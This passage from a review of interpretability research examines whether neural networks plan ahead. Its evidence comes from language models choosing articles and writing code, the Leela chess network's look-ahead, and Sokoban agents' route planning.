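Hanna and Ameisen built two similar tests. In one, the result of a subtraction determined whether a sentence needed "is" or "are", and the other used Spanish nouns that take "el" or "la". All the models were good at choosing the more common form in English, so their results on the less common form are more informative.

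| Task | Example | How often models chose the less common form when it was right | Effect of changing the planned word's features |
|---|---|---|---|
| a / an | "Someone who handles financial records is" → "an accountant" | "an": never at 0.6B and 1.7B, rising through 4B and 8B to over 80% at 14B | Large for "an", almost none for "a" |
| is / are | "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" → "is 1" | "is": the smallest models fail, 4B is just below chance, 8B and above are always right | Large for "is", none for "are" |
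| el / la | "El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es" → "el pulpo" (the octopus) | "la": improves with size but never exceeds 60% | Little for either |

When the small models failed the subtraction task, they still produced the right number, even though it clashed with the verb, as in "there are 1 dog". They could work out the number in time to write it, but they didn't use it to choose the verb.

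In Spanish, few features for the planned noun were active, and some of those represented the English word, which has no grammatical gender. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that Qwen3 is weaker in languages other than English and Chinese. A small test in Chinese, where the noun determines the measure word before it, worked better. When they swapped the planning features of two prompts, the largest model switched to the expected measure word in about half of cases.

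### Removing and amplifying the planned noun

To test the graphs, the researchers selected features that were active at "is" and either promoted the planned noun or responded mainly to texts containing it. They set these features to zero where a model had chosen the right article and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one. Removing the features made "an" less likely when it was correct, and amplifying them made it much more likely. Amplifying randomly chosen features didn't help.

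The same changes had almost no effect on "a". Since "a" is far more common in English, a model can write it by default without representing the noun. It needs the noun's features mainly to write "an" instead. A correct "a" is therefore very weak evidence of planning.

Amplification also worked in the 4B and 8B models, which often chose the wrong article. When these models failed to produce a required "an", far fewer features for the planned noun were active than when they succeeded. This suggests that they had learned at least part of the mechanism that links the noun to its article but didn't always activate the noun's features early enough. These features were rarely active in the two smallest models.

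The features that promote "an" appear to be a necessary link between the "accountant" features and the model's choice of "an". A simpler explanation would be that the "accountant" features raise the score for "an" directly, because the two happen to point in similar directions, and that this combines with a general tendency to write an article after "is". To test this, the researchers changed the noun's features while holding all other features fixed, so that the change could affect the output only directly. The effects became much smaller, and amplifying the noun's features hurt as often as it helped.

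These experiments measured the article's probability, so they mainly test backward planning. Steering the models on fragments of children's stories gives evidence that the same features lead to the noun. The features often made a model write the planned noun, but seldom with "a" or "an" before it. So they don't automatically produce the article, and how the noun affects the article seems to depend on the sentence.

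The plan is also easy to override with text that doesn't fit the planned word. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct article, the larger models wrote the intended noun over 80% of the time. After the wrong article, even the best did so only 30% to 40% of the time. On the subtraction task, Qwen3 14B and 32B often changed their answer to 1 if the text already said "there is".

### Whether "an accountant" is one stored phrase

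A model might treat "an accountant" as a single long word, much as it treats "New York". Writing "an" would then involve no more planning than writing "New". Hanna and Ameisen reply that this is much less plausible for "is 1" in "there is 1 dog left", where the model also uses the later word to choose the earlier one. Their reply is only partly convincing, because "there is 1" is a fairly common phrase.

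In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) studied the vectors that three small models use to represent input tokens. They trained a linear classifier to separate tokens that begin with a vowel sound from those that begin with a consonant sound, using only words whose spelling matches their sound. When tested on exceptions such as "hour" and "university", it classified 129 of 132 correctly across the three models, so the vectors contain information about sound as well as spelling.

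The classifier also gave them a direction for the initial sound, which they used to build invented tokens:

invented token = realistic random vector with its sound component removed + α × sound direction

Changing α alters only how vowel-like the start of the word is. The researchers put each token in a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a …" and had the model translate it into English. As α increased, all three models moved from a strong preference for "a" to a weaker preference for "an". Memorized phrases can't explain this, because the tokens never appeared in training.

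However, the prompt contained the invented word, so the models only had to find it, not work out which noun was coming. Kim and Lee also report, from an analysis with the *Future Lens* decoder, that the models choose an article by predicting the next word and using its sound.

One of the models was Gemma 3 1B, which is smaller than the Qwen3 1.7B model that never wrote "an" in the profession test. The two models come from different families, but the contrast suggests that small models can learn the rule for articles and still fail to apply it when they have to work out the noun first.

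### Steering the answer to a question

Maar and colleagues tested articles with the steering method they had used for rhymes. They paired nouns that need different articles, such as "eye" and "heart" or "elephant" and "whale". For each noun, they built a steering vector from 13 questions that strongly suggested it, and used another five for testing. They added the vector at one token near the end of the question, before the model began its answer.

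In all 23 models, steering towards a noun made both the noun and the article that fits it more common. For example, steering from "eye" towards "heart" made "an" less common and "a" more common. Shifts towards "an" are more informative than shifts towards "a", since a model may write "a" by default.

Steering had a much weaker effect than it did on rhymes. When a question strongly suggested one noun, steering the models toward the other made them produce it only a fraction as often as when they were asked about it directly. Steering changed the answer more easily when either noun was plausible, as in "What large mammal is endangered?" Maar and colleagues suggest that information about the answer is spread over several positions and layers.

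Changes usually worked best at the last word of the question. They worked best at the question mark only for Qwen3 14B on the suggestive questions, and for the Llama and Qwen models on the neutral ones. As with rhymes, a change at the last word may alter a cue to the answer rather than an answer the model has already chosen. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the coming noun affects the article than that the model had chosen the noun by the end of the question.

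The researchers also tried a subtraction task on Gemma 3 27B, with questions whose answer was 1 or 3. When the answer was 3, steering towards 1 changed the number in 9% of cases. In their main example, about three keys, the steered model produced "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When they added "is" to the prompt instead, the model never answered "1". The verb therefore can't explain the change in the number, so the steering vector must have carried some information about the answer itself.

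In the other direction, steering from 1 towards 3 changed the verb to "are" in 53% of cases but never changed the number. Steering seems to have switched the model from singular to plural more than it changed the number the model planned. The experiment had only ten test questions for each answer, so it shows at most that planning can explain some of the cases.

The mechanism also differs from the one for rhymes. In Gemma 2 9B, the attention heads that carry the rhyme contribute little when the model answers questions, and a different head in a later layer is particularly important for that task. Hanna and Ameisen likewise conclude that models learn to plan for individual tasks rather than learning one general planning mechanism. A model's success with articles is therefore little reason to expect it to plan elsewhere, such as in a reasoning trace.

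### Searching a whole program for plans

In these experiments, the researchers knew in advance which word the model might be planning. Planning is harder to find in code, because almost any later token could be a target. Nainani and colleagues built a partly automated search based on the two requirements in their definition of planning. The first is future-token encoding, which means that an early feature promotes the later token. The second is precursor influence, which means that suppressing the feature removes that token and changes the text leading to it.

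Testing every feature at every position would take millions of runs for each prompt, so the search narrows them down:

1. Find the 20,000 to 30,000 combinations of feature, layer and position that matter most for the next token. Together they have to recover at least 60% of the model's original prediction.
2. Keep those that promote a later token, and group the ones at the same layer and position that promote the same token. A group has about 50 members on average.
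3. Suppress each group and let the model continue, to test for precursor influence.
4. For each group that passes, work backwards to find the earliest position at which suppression still removes the target.
5. Label a feature as improvisation if it affects the later token only just before the model writes it.

They applied this to Gemma 2 2B on a set of basic Python problems. In one, the model had to sort a list of school subjects and marks by the second value in each pair. It wrote `sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`, where `x[1]` is the second value because Python counts from zero.

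After `sorted(marks`, the model could write a comma and specify how to sort, or close the bracket. A feature at the word "sorted" already promoted "1", which came eight tokens after the comma. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket immediately. `sorted(marks)` is valid code, but it sorts by subject name and fails the tests. They conclude that the model wrote the comma because it was planning to write "1".

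The change in the output is less specific than it seems, because any disturbance that made the model close the bracket early would also have removed the "1". The sorting rule that contains the "1" can't follow a closed bracket. The evidence linking the feature to "1" in particular is that it promotes that token. But the researchers found that some features met both requirements even though only one of their ten most promoted tokens appeared later and the rest seemed unrelated to the task. They also don't report a comparison with randomly chosen features, which Hanna and Ameisen made for articles.

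### How often the model planned its code

The researchers ran the search on 60 problems that the instruction-tuned model solved correctly. They classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and gave the other 36 neither label. The true share of planning could therefore be anywhere from about a fifth to four-fifths. A single label per program is also a simplification, since the model could switch between planning and improvisation from one token to the next.

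Some results fell into the "can't say" category. In a problem about divisible numbers, suppressing a feature for "for" broke the code, but "for" was already in the prompt. In another problem, suppressing a feature for a minus sign made the model write line after line of quotation marks.

Nainani and colleagues then gave the 24 classified problems to the base version of the model. It solved all 11 improvisation problems but only seven of the 13 planning problems. In one failure, features promoted both the "2" needed for the correct formula and a minus sign that led to a wrong one. Suppressing the minus sign made the model write the correct formula. The researchers infer that instruction tuning refines existing planning instead of creating it.

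That inference is plausible but rests on a few examples. The instruction-tuned model's perfect score follows from how the problems were selected, and the planning problems may be harder. Instruction tuning doesn't consistently help with articles and verbs either. Hanna and Ameisen found that base Qwen3 models were slightly better at choosing "an", whereas the instruction-tuned ones were much better at choosing "is". They attribute the difference to the emphasis on maths in the instruction-tuning data.

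### Plans found near the input

The "1" feature in the sorting example was in the network's first layer. Attention has moved information between positions only once by that layer, so the hidden state at "sorted" mostly reflects the word itself. Python programmers often write `x[1]` after `sorted`, and the feature may just record that association. One could test this by asking for a sort by the third value and checking whether the feature still promotes "1". Nainani and colleagues don't report such a test.

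Another of their examples is harder to defend. The model was asked to "find the nth tetrahedral number" and used the formula `(n * (n + 1) * (n + 2)) // 6`. The search traced the plan for the "2" in this formula to a first-layer feature at the word "find". But "find" comes before "tetrahedral", and a hidden state can't contain information from later in the text. The problem about divisible numbers begins with exactly the same words, so the hidden state at "find" must be identical in both problems, even though they require different programs.

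That feature can't be a plan for the tetrahedral formula. Suppressing it made the model abandon the formula, but perhaps because later positions use general information from "find", or because the large change disturbed them. The paper is also inconsistent about what the researchers suppressed. The main text lists "2", but the appendix lists "1", which was already in the prompt, so the case would fall under "can't say".

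A third example is more convincing. The model had to arrange digits into the largest number, and it began with `digits.sort()`. Just before it wrote `digits`, a feature in layer 17 of 26 promoted "sort", a word that wasn't in the prompt. The model had already processed the whole task description, so the feature could reflect a choice of method for this problem. With the feature suppressed, the model instead wrote a program that found the largest single digit. The plan is short, however, because only `digits` and a dot come before "sort".

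## Future moves inside the chess network Leela

Plans are easier to look for in chess than in code. Many positions have only one winning line of play, so researchers know which future moves a good network should represent.

Leela Chess Zero is the strongest chess engine built around a neural network. It normally pairs its network with a search program that tries out many continuations before each move. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the policy network without this search. The policy network takes a single board and assigns a probability to every legal move in one pass. A bot that plays without search, using a slightly smaller network, has reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, which is below the best human players but far above most amateurs. A network could play this well by applying very good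 rules of thumb to the current board, or by working out some of what will happen next.

### One position for each square

The network is a transformer with 15 layers, 24 attention heads per layer and about 109 million parameters. Its input sequence is the 64 squares of the board, so each square has its own hidden state at every layer. Unlike in a language model, attention runs in both directions between any two squares. The network scores a move using only the final hidden states of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on (the target square). Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also represent future moves at the squares those moves involve.

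Leela never writes out the rest of its plan. After the opponent replies, it processes the new board without the hidden states from its previous move. A representation of a later move therefore can't directly cause the network to play that move, as forward planning in a language model would require. The experiments test whether a representation of a later move affects the choice of the present one. This is closer to backward planning, and in games it is called look-ahead.

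The training also differs from next-token prediction on ordinary text, because this version of Leela learned to reproduce the results of searches by an earlier version. Training therefore favoured moves whose advantage becomes clear only several moves later, which directly encouraged the development of look-ahead.

### A knight sacrifice on g6

In one of the puzzles, White can win only by moving a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. These are the first, second and third half-moves, counting each player's turn as one. Giving up the knight makes sense only because the rook can then give checkmate on h4, so a network that chooses the knight move for the right reason needs some information about that square.

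Jenner and colleagues started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move and a known best line for both sides. They removed a puzzle if

- a much weaker network, with only 390,000 parameters, gave more than 10% probability to any of the player's correct moves,
- Leela gave less than 50% to any of those moves, or
- the weaker network gave less than 50% to the opponent's reply.

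The last rule keeps only positions where the opponent has one obvious reply, since otherwise nobody could reliably predict the third half-move. About 22,500 puzzles remained. Two later papers that use the same filter give the cut-offs for the weaker network as 5% and 70%.

### Patching one square at a time

Activation patching requires a second board that is almost the same but has a different best move. For each puzzle, the researchers generated a few hundred candidates by adding or removing a pawn, or by moving another piece to an empty square. They kept changes that cut Leela's probability for the original move to below 10% but hardly reduced the weaker network's preference for it. They dropped changes that made the position much better for the player, because these often create a stronger move elsewhere. From the rest, they chose the change that affected the weaker network's move probabilities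 least. The two boards in each pair therefore differ in a detail that changes Leela's output but has little effect on the weaker network's.

In the knight puzzle, the altered square was h6. It is on the same file as h4, so a piece on h6 would probably block the rook's check.

The researchers then patched hidden states from the altered board into Leela's run on the original one, at one square and one layer at a time, and measured the fall in

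log odds of the correct move = log( p / (1 − p) )

where p is the probability Leela gives to that move.

In the early layers, patching h6 had the largest effect, as expected, because the two inputs differ only there. In the middle layers, h4 became important. In the late layers, patching g6 had the largest effect, because the network calculates the knight move's score from that square.

The same sequence appeared across the whole set. At layer 10, patching the target square of the third half-move lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Even when the researchers picked the most important square for each puzzle from the 61 others, excluding the altered square and the first move's target, patching it lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

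The square of the opponent's reply was not important in the same way, and Jenner and colleagues are unsure why. The reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much computation, or disrupting the opponent's best reply may not make the player's first move look any worse.

### How information about the rook reaches the knight

If look-ahead explains these results, information at h4 has to reach g6 before the network scores the knight move. The researchers patched the output of each attention head in turn, and head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger average effect than the others. In 29.8% of puzzles, this head's strongest connection among all 4,096 pairs of squares ran from the target of the third half-move to the target of the first.

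They then set that attention entry to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. That is a large effect for one of the network's roughly 1.5 million attention entries. Removing the head's other 4,095 entries together had a much smaller effect. In most puzzles, zeroing the single entry lowered the log odds by less than 1.5, and other heads may carry the same information.

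To look ahead, a network also has to compute what a later move would achieve. By inspecting examples, Jenner and colleagues found that some of Leela's 360 attention heads follow the way a particular piece moves, including 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third half-move is a rook move to h4, the rook heads could help determine which squares the rook would attack from there.

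To test this, the researchers took the heads for the piece that makes the third half-move and blocked them from carrying information out of that move's target square. They left the connection to the piece's starting square intact so that the network could still represent the move. They used only puzzles whose best line continues beyond the third half-move, which excludes the knight puzzle. The log odds of the correct first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces or blocking a random square had little effect.

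### Reading the third half-move with a probe

The patching results show that the target square of the third half-move is important, but not that the network represents which move will happen there. For this, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe modelled on the way L12H12 computes its attention. Given the target square t₁ of the first half-move, the probe gives every square y on the board a score:

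score(y) = (U × hidden state at y) · (V × hidden state at t₁) + c

U and V are learned matrices and c is a learned constant. The square with the highest score is the predicted target of the third half-move. A second probe of the same form then predicts the square the piece will come from.

The probe's accuracy on held-out puzzles peaked at 92% after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights, so the probe alone can't have computed the answer from the board.

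That comparison doesn't rule out a simpler representation in the trained network. Leela might mark h4 as a strong square for the rook without representing that the rook move follows the pawn's capture. Probing the weaker network, which can't solve these puzzles, would have been a more demanding comparison. The high accuracy also depends on the choice of puzzles, because Leela solves all of them and each has a nearly forced line.

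### What the choice of puzzles means for the claim

Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles that were likely to need look-ahead, so their figures can't show how often Leela looks ahead in an ordinary game. They don't claim that it does so in every position. They filtered the puzzles using the two networks' move probabilities, not their hidden states, so the selection didn't guarantee that the third half-move's square would be important.

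The filters also changed the kind of tactics in the data. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the first two half-moves land on the same square, compared with 47% of the original puzzles. This usually happens because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent captures it, as on g6.

When the researchers analysed the remaining 17% of puzzles separately, most effects were weaker but had the same pattern. The exception was the head L12H12, where removing the single connection between the third and first half-moves mattered less than removing all the other connections. The head therefore seems to be at least partly specialised for sacrifices, and its results don't describe look-ahead in general.

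A network with a specialised head may represent a sequence of moves and use it to choose the first one. Or it may have learned many tactical patterns, such as a knight sacrifice that lets a rook give mate, each of which involves the square of a later move. The interventions rule out heuristics that ignore the follow-up, but they don't show whether Leela works out the follow-up or recognises it from a learned pattern.

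### How far ahead the effect reaches

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the experiments to longer sequences of moves and sorted the puzzles by which half-moves share a target square. The knight puzzle is labeled 112 because the first two half-moves land on one square and the third lands on another. In a 123 puzzle, all three squares differ.

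In most types of puzzle with five half-moves, patching the target square of the fifth half-move also lowered the log odds of the correct first move. The size of the effect depended mainly on the pattern of the last three half-moves.

| Last three half-moves | Example label | Effect of patching the fifth half-move's square |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and the player then moves elsewhere | 11223 | Strong |
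| All three land on different squares | 11234 | Moderate |
| The opponent moves to a new square, and the player captures there | 11233 | Weak |

The same order held for the third half-move in shorter puzzles, and to some extent for the seventh in longer ones. At the seventh, the patching effect was small and a probe did only slightly better than on a random network. Cruz concludes that the seventh is near the limit of Leela's look-ahead. The count includes both players' turns and the move Leela is about to make, so the seventh half-move is Leela's fourth move, though this is sometimes described as looking seven moves ahead.

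Again, patching the opponent's half-moves had no important direct effect. But probes could predict their target squares with high accuracy, so the network represents the opponent's replies. The probes were less accurate on the fourth half-move, which is the opponent's, than on the fifth, which is the player's.

L12H12 was also involved in the longer lines. In 11223 puzzles, where the player makes two sacrifices in a row, it carried information from the square of the fifth half-move to the squares of the third and first. Cruz argues that the head responds to a pattern of moves wherever it occurs in the line, as one would expect if the network reused one mechanism for several steps. A few types of puzzle, such as 12334, did not fit this account.

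Other heads seem to handle other situations. L12H12 mattered most when the line led to checkmate, while L12H17 was more important when it did not. In puzzles labelled 122 or 123, patching any single head had little effect.

This variety makes it harder to describe Leela as running a single look-ahead procedure, because a program that simulated moves one after another would work the same way whether or not a piece was captured. Cruz accepts that the experiments can't distinguish real planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

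### Look-ahead along a line and search over many

Look-ahead can follow a single line of play, whereas search involves exploring several lines and comparing where they lead. Leela's external search program does this by building a tree of positions. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe how it chooses which branch to explore next. At each position, it follows the move with the highest value of

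Q + c × P × √(total visits to all moves here) / (1 + visits to this move)

Q is the average result of the positions explored after that move, P is the probability that the policy network gave it, and c controls how much weight P has. The second term is largest for moves with a high P that the search has seldom tried. Q changes as the search explores more positions, so the search may switch to a different line. When the search ends, the engine plays the move it has visited most.

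Jenner and colleagues studied only the best line in each puzzle, so their results are evidence of look-ahead but not of search inside the network. Cruz looked for a second line. From more than four million puzzles, he selected about 600, none leading to checkmate, in which Leela gave at least 30% probability to each of two first moves and was confident about how both lines would continue.

Patching the square of one line's third half-move often made Leela more likely to choose the other line's first move. Leela therefore seems to represent the continuations of both lines during a single pass. The attention head L12H12 carried information from the third half-move to the first within each line, but not between the two lines.

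This is better described as two cases of look-ahead than as search. The probabilities of all legal moves add up to one, so anything that lowers B's score raises A's probability. The two lines might therefore compete only when the network converts its scores into probabilities. The effects were also smaller than in the puzzles with one line, and the four groups Cruz reports contain between 36 and 111 puzzles each.

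There is no evidence that the network uses what it finds on one line to decide which line to examine next. It also has a fixed number of layers, so it can't spend longer on a harder position. Cruz built positions by hand in which two first moves led to checkmate on the player's next turn. Leela sometimes chose neither, although even a short systematic search would have found both. Researchers have reconstructed the planning procedure in more detail for networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban or find paths than for Leela.

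### Reading move preferences layer by layer

Sandmann and colleagues asked whether Leela's output always follows what its look-ahead finds. They studied the same network, which they say has about 95 million parameters, and read off the move it would choose after each layer.

The method is a version of the logit lens, which applies a network's usual output step to the hidden states of an earlier layer. It reads the network after a given layer by setting the outputs of all later attention and MLP blocks to zero and calculating the move probabilities as usual. Leela rescales its residual stream within every layer, so the method keeps those steps. The policy head uses all 64 squares, so the method shows the move probabilities that the whole board's hidden states would produce at that depth.

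The researchers tested these intermediate choices by having versions of the network, each cut off after a different layer, play against one another. Playing strength rose slowly through the middle layers and then sharply at the end. On the Elo scale, a standard measure of chess strength, the version cut off after the first layer was rated 609, those cut off after the middle layers around 1,000, the one cut off after the second-to-last layer 1,670, and the full network 2,268.

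One puzzle has the same structure as the sacrifice on g6. Black gives up a knight on g3, a pawn captures it, and a rook gives checkmate on h6. Before the first layer, the network favours queen moves. In the early layers it favours captures, and in layers 9 and 10 it favours a queen check that loses the queen. At layer 12, it gives a 52% probability to moving the rook to h6 immediately. The full network gives 88% to the knight sacrifice.

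The rook move to h6 is also the third half-move of the winning line. Leela's representation of this later move may have been strong enough at layer 12 to directly affect its choice of the current move. But Sandmann and colleagues give a more ordinary explanation, that the rook move creates threats along the h-file.

### Solutions that disappear in the last layers

In some puzzles, an intermediate layer ranks the correct move first but the full network plays something else. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. In one, capturing on f1 with the queen forces checkmate on the next turn, and every other move loses. The capture has the highest probability after every layer except the last, peaking at 88% at layer 12. The final layer reduces it to 6% and gives the highest probability to moving the queen to c8.

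Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, the researchers found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. The filters select difficult tactics, so these counts don't give the failure rate in ordinary play. In a more general set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela solved 88.6%. The paper's results for that set imply that Leela forgot roughly 450 of the rest, or 4% to 5% of the set and around 40% of its failures.

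Finding the correct move at an intermediate layer doesn't show that look-ahead produced it. The queen capture on f1 already had the highest probability after the first layer, when the network favours captures in general. The network could also reach the right move by chance at one of its many intermediate layers. However, in 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move was still the network's choice after the final layer's attention step and only the last MLP overturned it, which is hard to explain as a lucky guess in an early layer.

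The researchers repeated the earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles to see whether look-ahead had failed. Patching the third half-move's square had an unusually large effect, as it did in solved puzzles. By their criterion, which compares this effect with that of patching random squares, look-ahead was present in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles they could test. A probe predicted the third half-move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

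A stricter test used 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move was still the network's top choice after the second-to-last layer. Removing the single connection in L12H12 changed the top choice in 29.9% of them, compared with 5.8% for removing the strongest other connection in that head. Also removing the corresponding connection in another head, L13H3, raised the figure to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% for a similar control.

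Look-ahead was therefore necessary for the intermediate solution in a substantial share of these puzzles. The true share may be higher, since information can also travel by other routes. But simpler rules may still have been enough to favour the correct move in many forgotten puzzles.

Leela's second output, the value head, estimates the result of the game. In forgotten puzzles, it gave the player an average winning chance of 22% before the correct move and 76% after it. The hidden states contain information that favours the move, but the value head mostly reflects the win only after the move is played, so it would be too strong to say that the network as a whole evaluates the position as winning beforehand.

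### A learned preference for safe moves

The correct moves in forgotten puzzles are mostly aggressive. About 77% are checks and 78% are captures, and 87% of the puzzles involve a sacrifice. In 68% of cases, the full network replaces the correct move with a quiet one, which is neither a check nor a capture. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the cause was a learned prior, a general preference that works well in most games but is wrong in these positions.

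They measured such preferences with scoring formulas from Stockfish 8, an older chess engine whose programmers wrote separate formulas for properties such as king safety and threats. For each property and layer, they calculated

preference = Σ (probability of the move at this layer) × (change in the property if the player makes the move)

where the sum is over all legal moves. The early and middle layers tended to favour moves that threatened the opponent. The late layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

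The researchers then used steering to weaken the late preference. Using positions from ordinary games, they found the average direction of change in hidden states that would put more weight on reducing the opponent's threats. They subtracted a vector in that direction at the second-to-last layer. With this change, Leela solved 519 puzzles in the general set that it had previously failed, and failed 129 that it had previously solved. It also solved 71.7% of the separate set of 8,648 forgotten puzzles. Random vectors of the same size had much less effect.

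This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the failures, but weaker evidence that removing the preference only uncovers a solution that look-ahead had found. With the same steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so steering does more than restore lost solutions. Aggressive moves usually work in puzzles, so a general push towards aggression would help with many of them. The steering vector was also half as long as a typical hidden state, which is a large change.

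The researchers tested whether Leela's training would have favoured safe moves in these positions by running the search that generates its training targets on each forgotten puzzle. On average, 93.1% of the search's visits went to the correct move, so training on these positions would have favoured the solution, but they probably never occurred in training. The final layer still makes the network much stronger overall, raising its Elo from 1,670 to 2,268, so the preference for safe moves seems to be part of a useful adjustment that goes wrong in rare positions.

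Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks, but they intervened on only one network. They also cite studies of language models in which late layers override a correct answer decodable from earlier ones, sometimes because the prompt contains false examples. An answer decoded from a middle layer is not yet a latent commitment, because later layers may still replace it.

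In Leela, the external search can correct the override by trying a move that the policy network underrates and finding that it wins. Sandmann and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning on reasoning traces lacks this correction, because a language model whose priors prevent it from ever sampling a successful solution is never rewarded for one. They offer this as an analogy and did not test it on language models.

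## Planning in Sokoban and path-finding networks

The experiments on Leela show that it represents later moves, but they don't show how it finds them. Researchers have traced more of the planning procedure in smaller networks, where a plan is a route across a grid or through a tree.

### The puzzle and the agent

In Sokoban, the player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The usual test version has four boxes, four targets and an 8 × 8 playing area. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless early push can make a level unsolvable.

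The agent in these studies is a deep repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent convolutional network that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its hidden state has a set of numbers for every square of the board, and each of the network's three layers updates a square's numbers using those of the square and its neighbours. The network runs through the three layers three times before every move. Unlike Leela, it carries its hidden state from one move to the next, so it can keep working on the same plan.

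The agent learns by model-free reinforcement learning, which means it has no separate component for simulating what its moves will do. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) gave their agent a reward of 1 for each box placed on a target, 10 for finishing the level and −0.1 for every move, with no direct reward for forming an internal plan.

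### Reading a route from the hidden state

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say that an agent plans if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and is influenced by them when it acts. To look for such sequences, they trained linear probes to predict two things about each square:

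- the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, if it ever does
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, if it ever does

The simplest probes read only the 32 numbers that one layer holds for the square in question. They did far better than probes that read the same part of the raw board, so the network must have done most of the combining of information from elsewhere on the board.

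The predictions, drawn as arrows, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. As the network computes, it extends several routes at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In one level, the agent first represents a short route that turns out to be blocked, then replaces it with a longer one. In another, it reassigns a box to a different target. These examples suggest that the agent evaluates its plans, but the researchers chose the examples by eye.

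A measurement over 1,000 episodes supports the same account. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps, which gave it 15 extra passes through its layers. Over those passes, the decoded plan predicted the agent's later actions steadily better.

### Moving the agent to a longer route

To test whether the plan affects behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short and a long solution. The agent normally took the short route. The researchers then added probe vectors to its hidden state, marking the squares of the short route as "never" and the start of the long route with the direction to follow. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route.

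| Layer changed | Agent's walking route | Same, with random vectors | Box's route | Same, with random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In the examples shown, the decoded plan also switched to the long route, so the agent seems to have formed a new plan instead of just being pushed off course. However, the test was fairly easy because the levels were simple and the researchers renewed the "never" marks at every move.

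Taufeeque and colleagues changed the planned direction of a box on difficult standard levels and measured whether the agent's next action followed the change. It did in 49% of cases, and in 83% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success with any of them. Many of the failures were changes that would have trapped the box, which the agent tended not to carry out.

Changing the agent's own planned direction worked in only 21% of cases even by the more generous measure, which seems to contradict the first table column. A later paper from the same group, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), gives a likely reason. The representation of the agent's own movement matters only when the agent isn't pushing a box. In the hand-built levels, the agent was walking to the boxes, so its own route mattered.

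### What the agent does with extra time

In the 2024 study, making the agent wait for six moves at the start of a level raised its success rate by 4.7%. The benefit fell slightly beyond 16 waiting moves. In the levels that the agent solved only with this extra time, it put the first box on a target about four moves too early when it didn't wait. Waiting let it find a solution that took the later boxes into account.

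The trained agent also gains extra time to plan by sometimes walking in a loop without touching a box, although every move reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found that most loops began in the first five moves. The decoded plan was worse than usual when a loop began, with an F1 score of 51% compared with 68% at matched moments outside loops, and it then improved faster than usual. Forcing the agent to wait for six moves eliminated about three-quarters of the early loops, and an agent retrained with a smaller penalty for a "do nothing" action used that action in place of many of them.

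This is good evidence that most loops serve to give the network more computation, much as padding zeros seem to have done in Wu and colleagues' multiplication task.

### How the network extends and prunes a route

The 2025 paper replaced the probes with a simpler method, labelling the network's channels by hand. The three layers have 96 channels in total, each with one number per square, and the researchers identified 59 of them as path channels. For example, a "right" channel for boxes is highly active on squares from which a box will later move right. Clearing what the path channels had stored from earlier moves lowered the solve rate by 57.6%. Clearing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while clearing the same number of path channels, chosen at random, lowered it by 41.3%.

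Because the plan is visible in individual channels, the researchers could read much of the procedure from the network's weights:

1. **Start.** The network activates path channels next to the boxes, the agent and the targets.
2. **Extend.** Some weights copy this activity one square further along the channel's direction, forward from boxes and backward from targets. Weaker ones add a turn.
3. **Prune.** Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same weights carry these back along the route, which removes a path that leads nowhere and lets an alternative develop.
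4. **Choose.** Where two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

In a level with two equally good routes, the network normally settled on one within a couple of moves. When the researchers removed the weights connecting the two competing directions, both routes stayed active.

This partly revises the group's 2024 conclusion, held with low confidence, that the agent does not search among several plans. The group has since found competing routes and a mechanism for choosing between them. But the path channels don't add up the length of each route. The agent tends to take shorter routes mainly because they connect a box to its target first, and the researchers exploited this to make it take the longer of two paths. The agent therefore evaluates plans, but by a rule that only approximates the reward it was trained on.

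The agent's routes are also limited in length. With an output stage adapted to larger boards, the 2024 agent solved simple zigzag levels up to 15 × 15 but failed on larger ones, however long it waited. In the later study, multiplying the route-extending weights by 1.4 let the agent solve a 40 × 40 level. Long routes seem to fail at least partly because the network activity representing them is too weak to last.

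### Working backward through a tree

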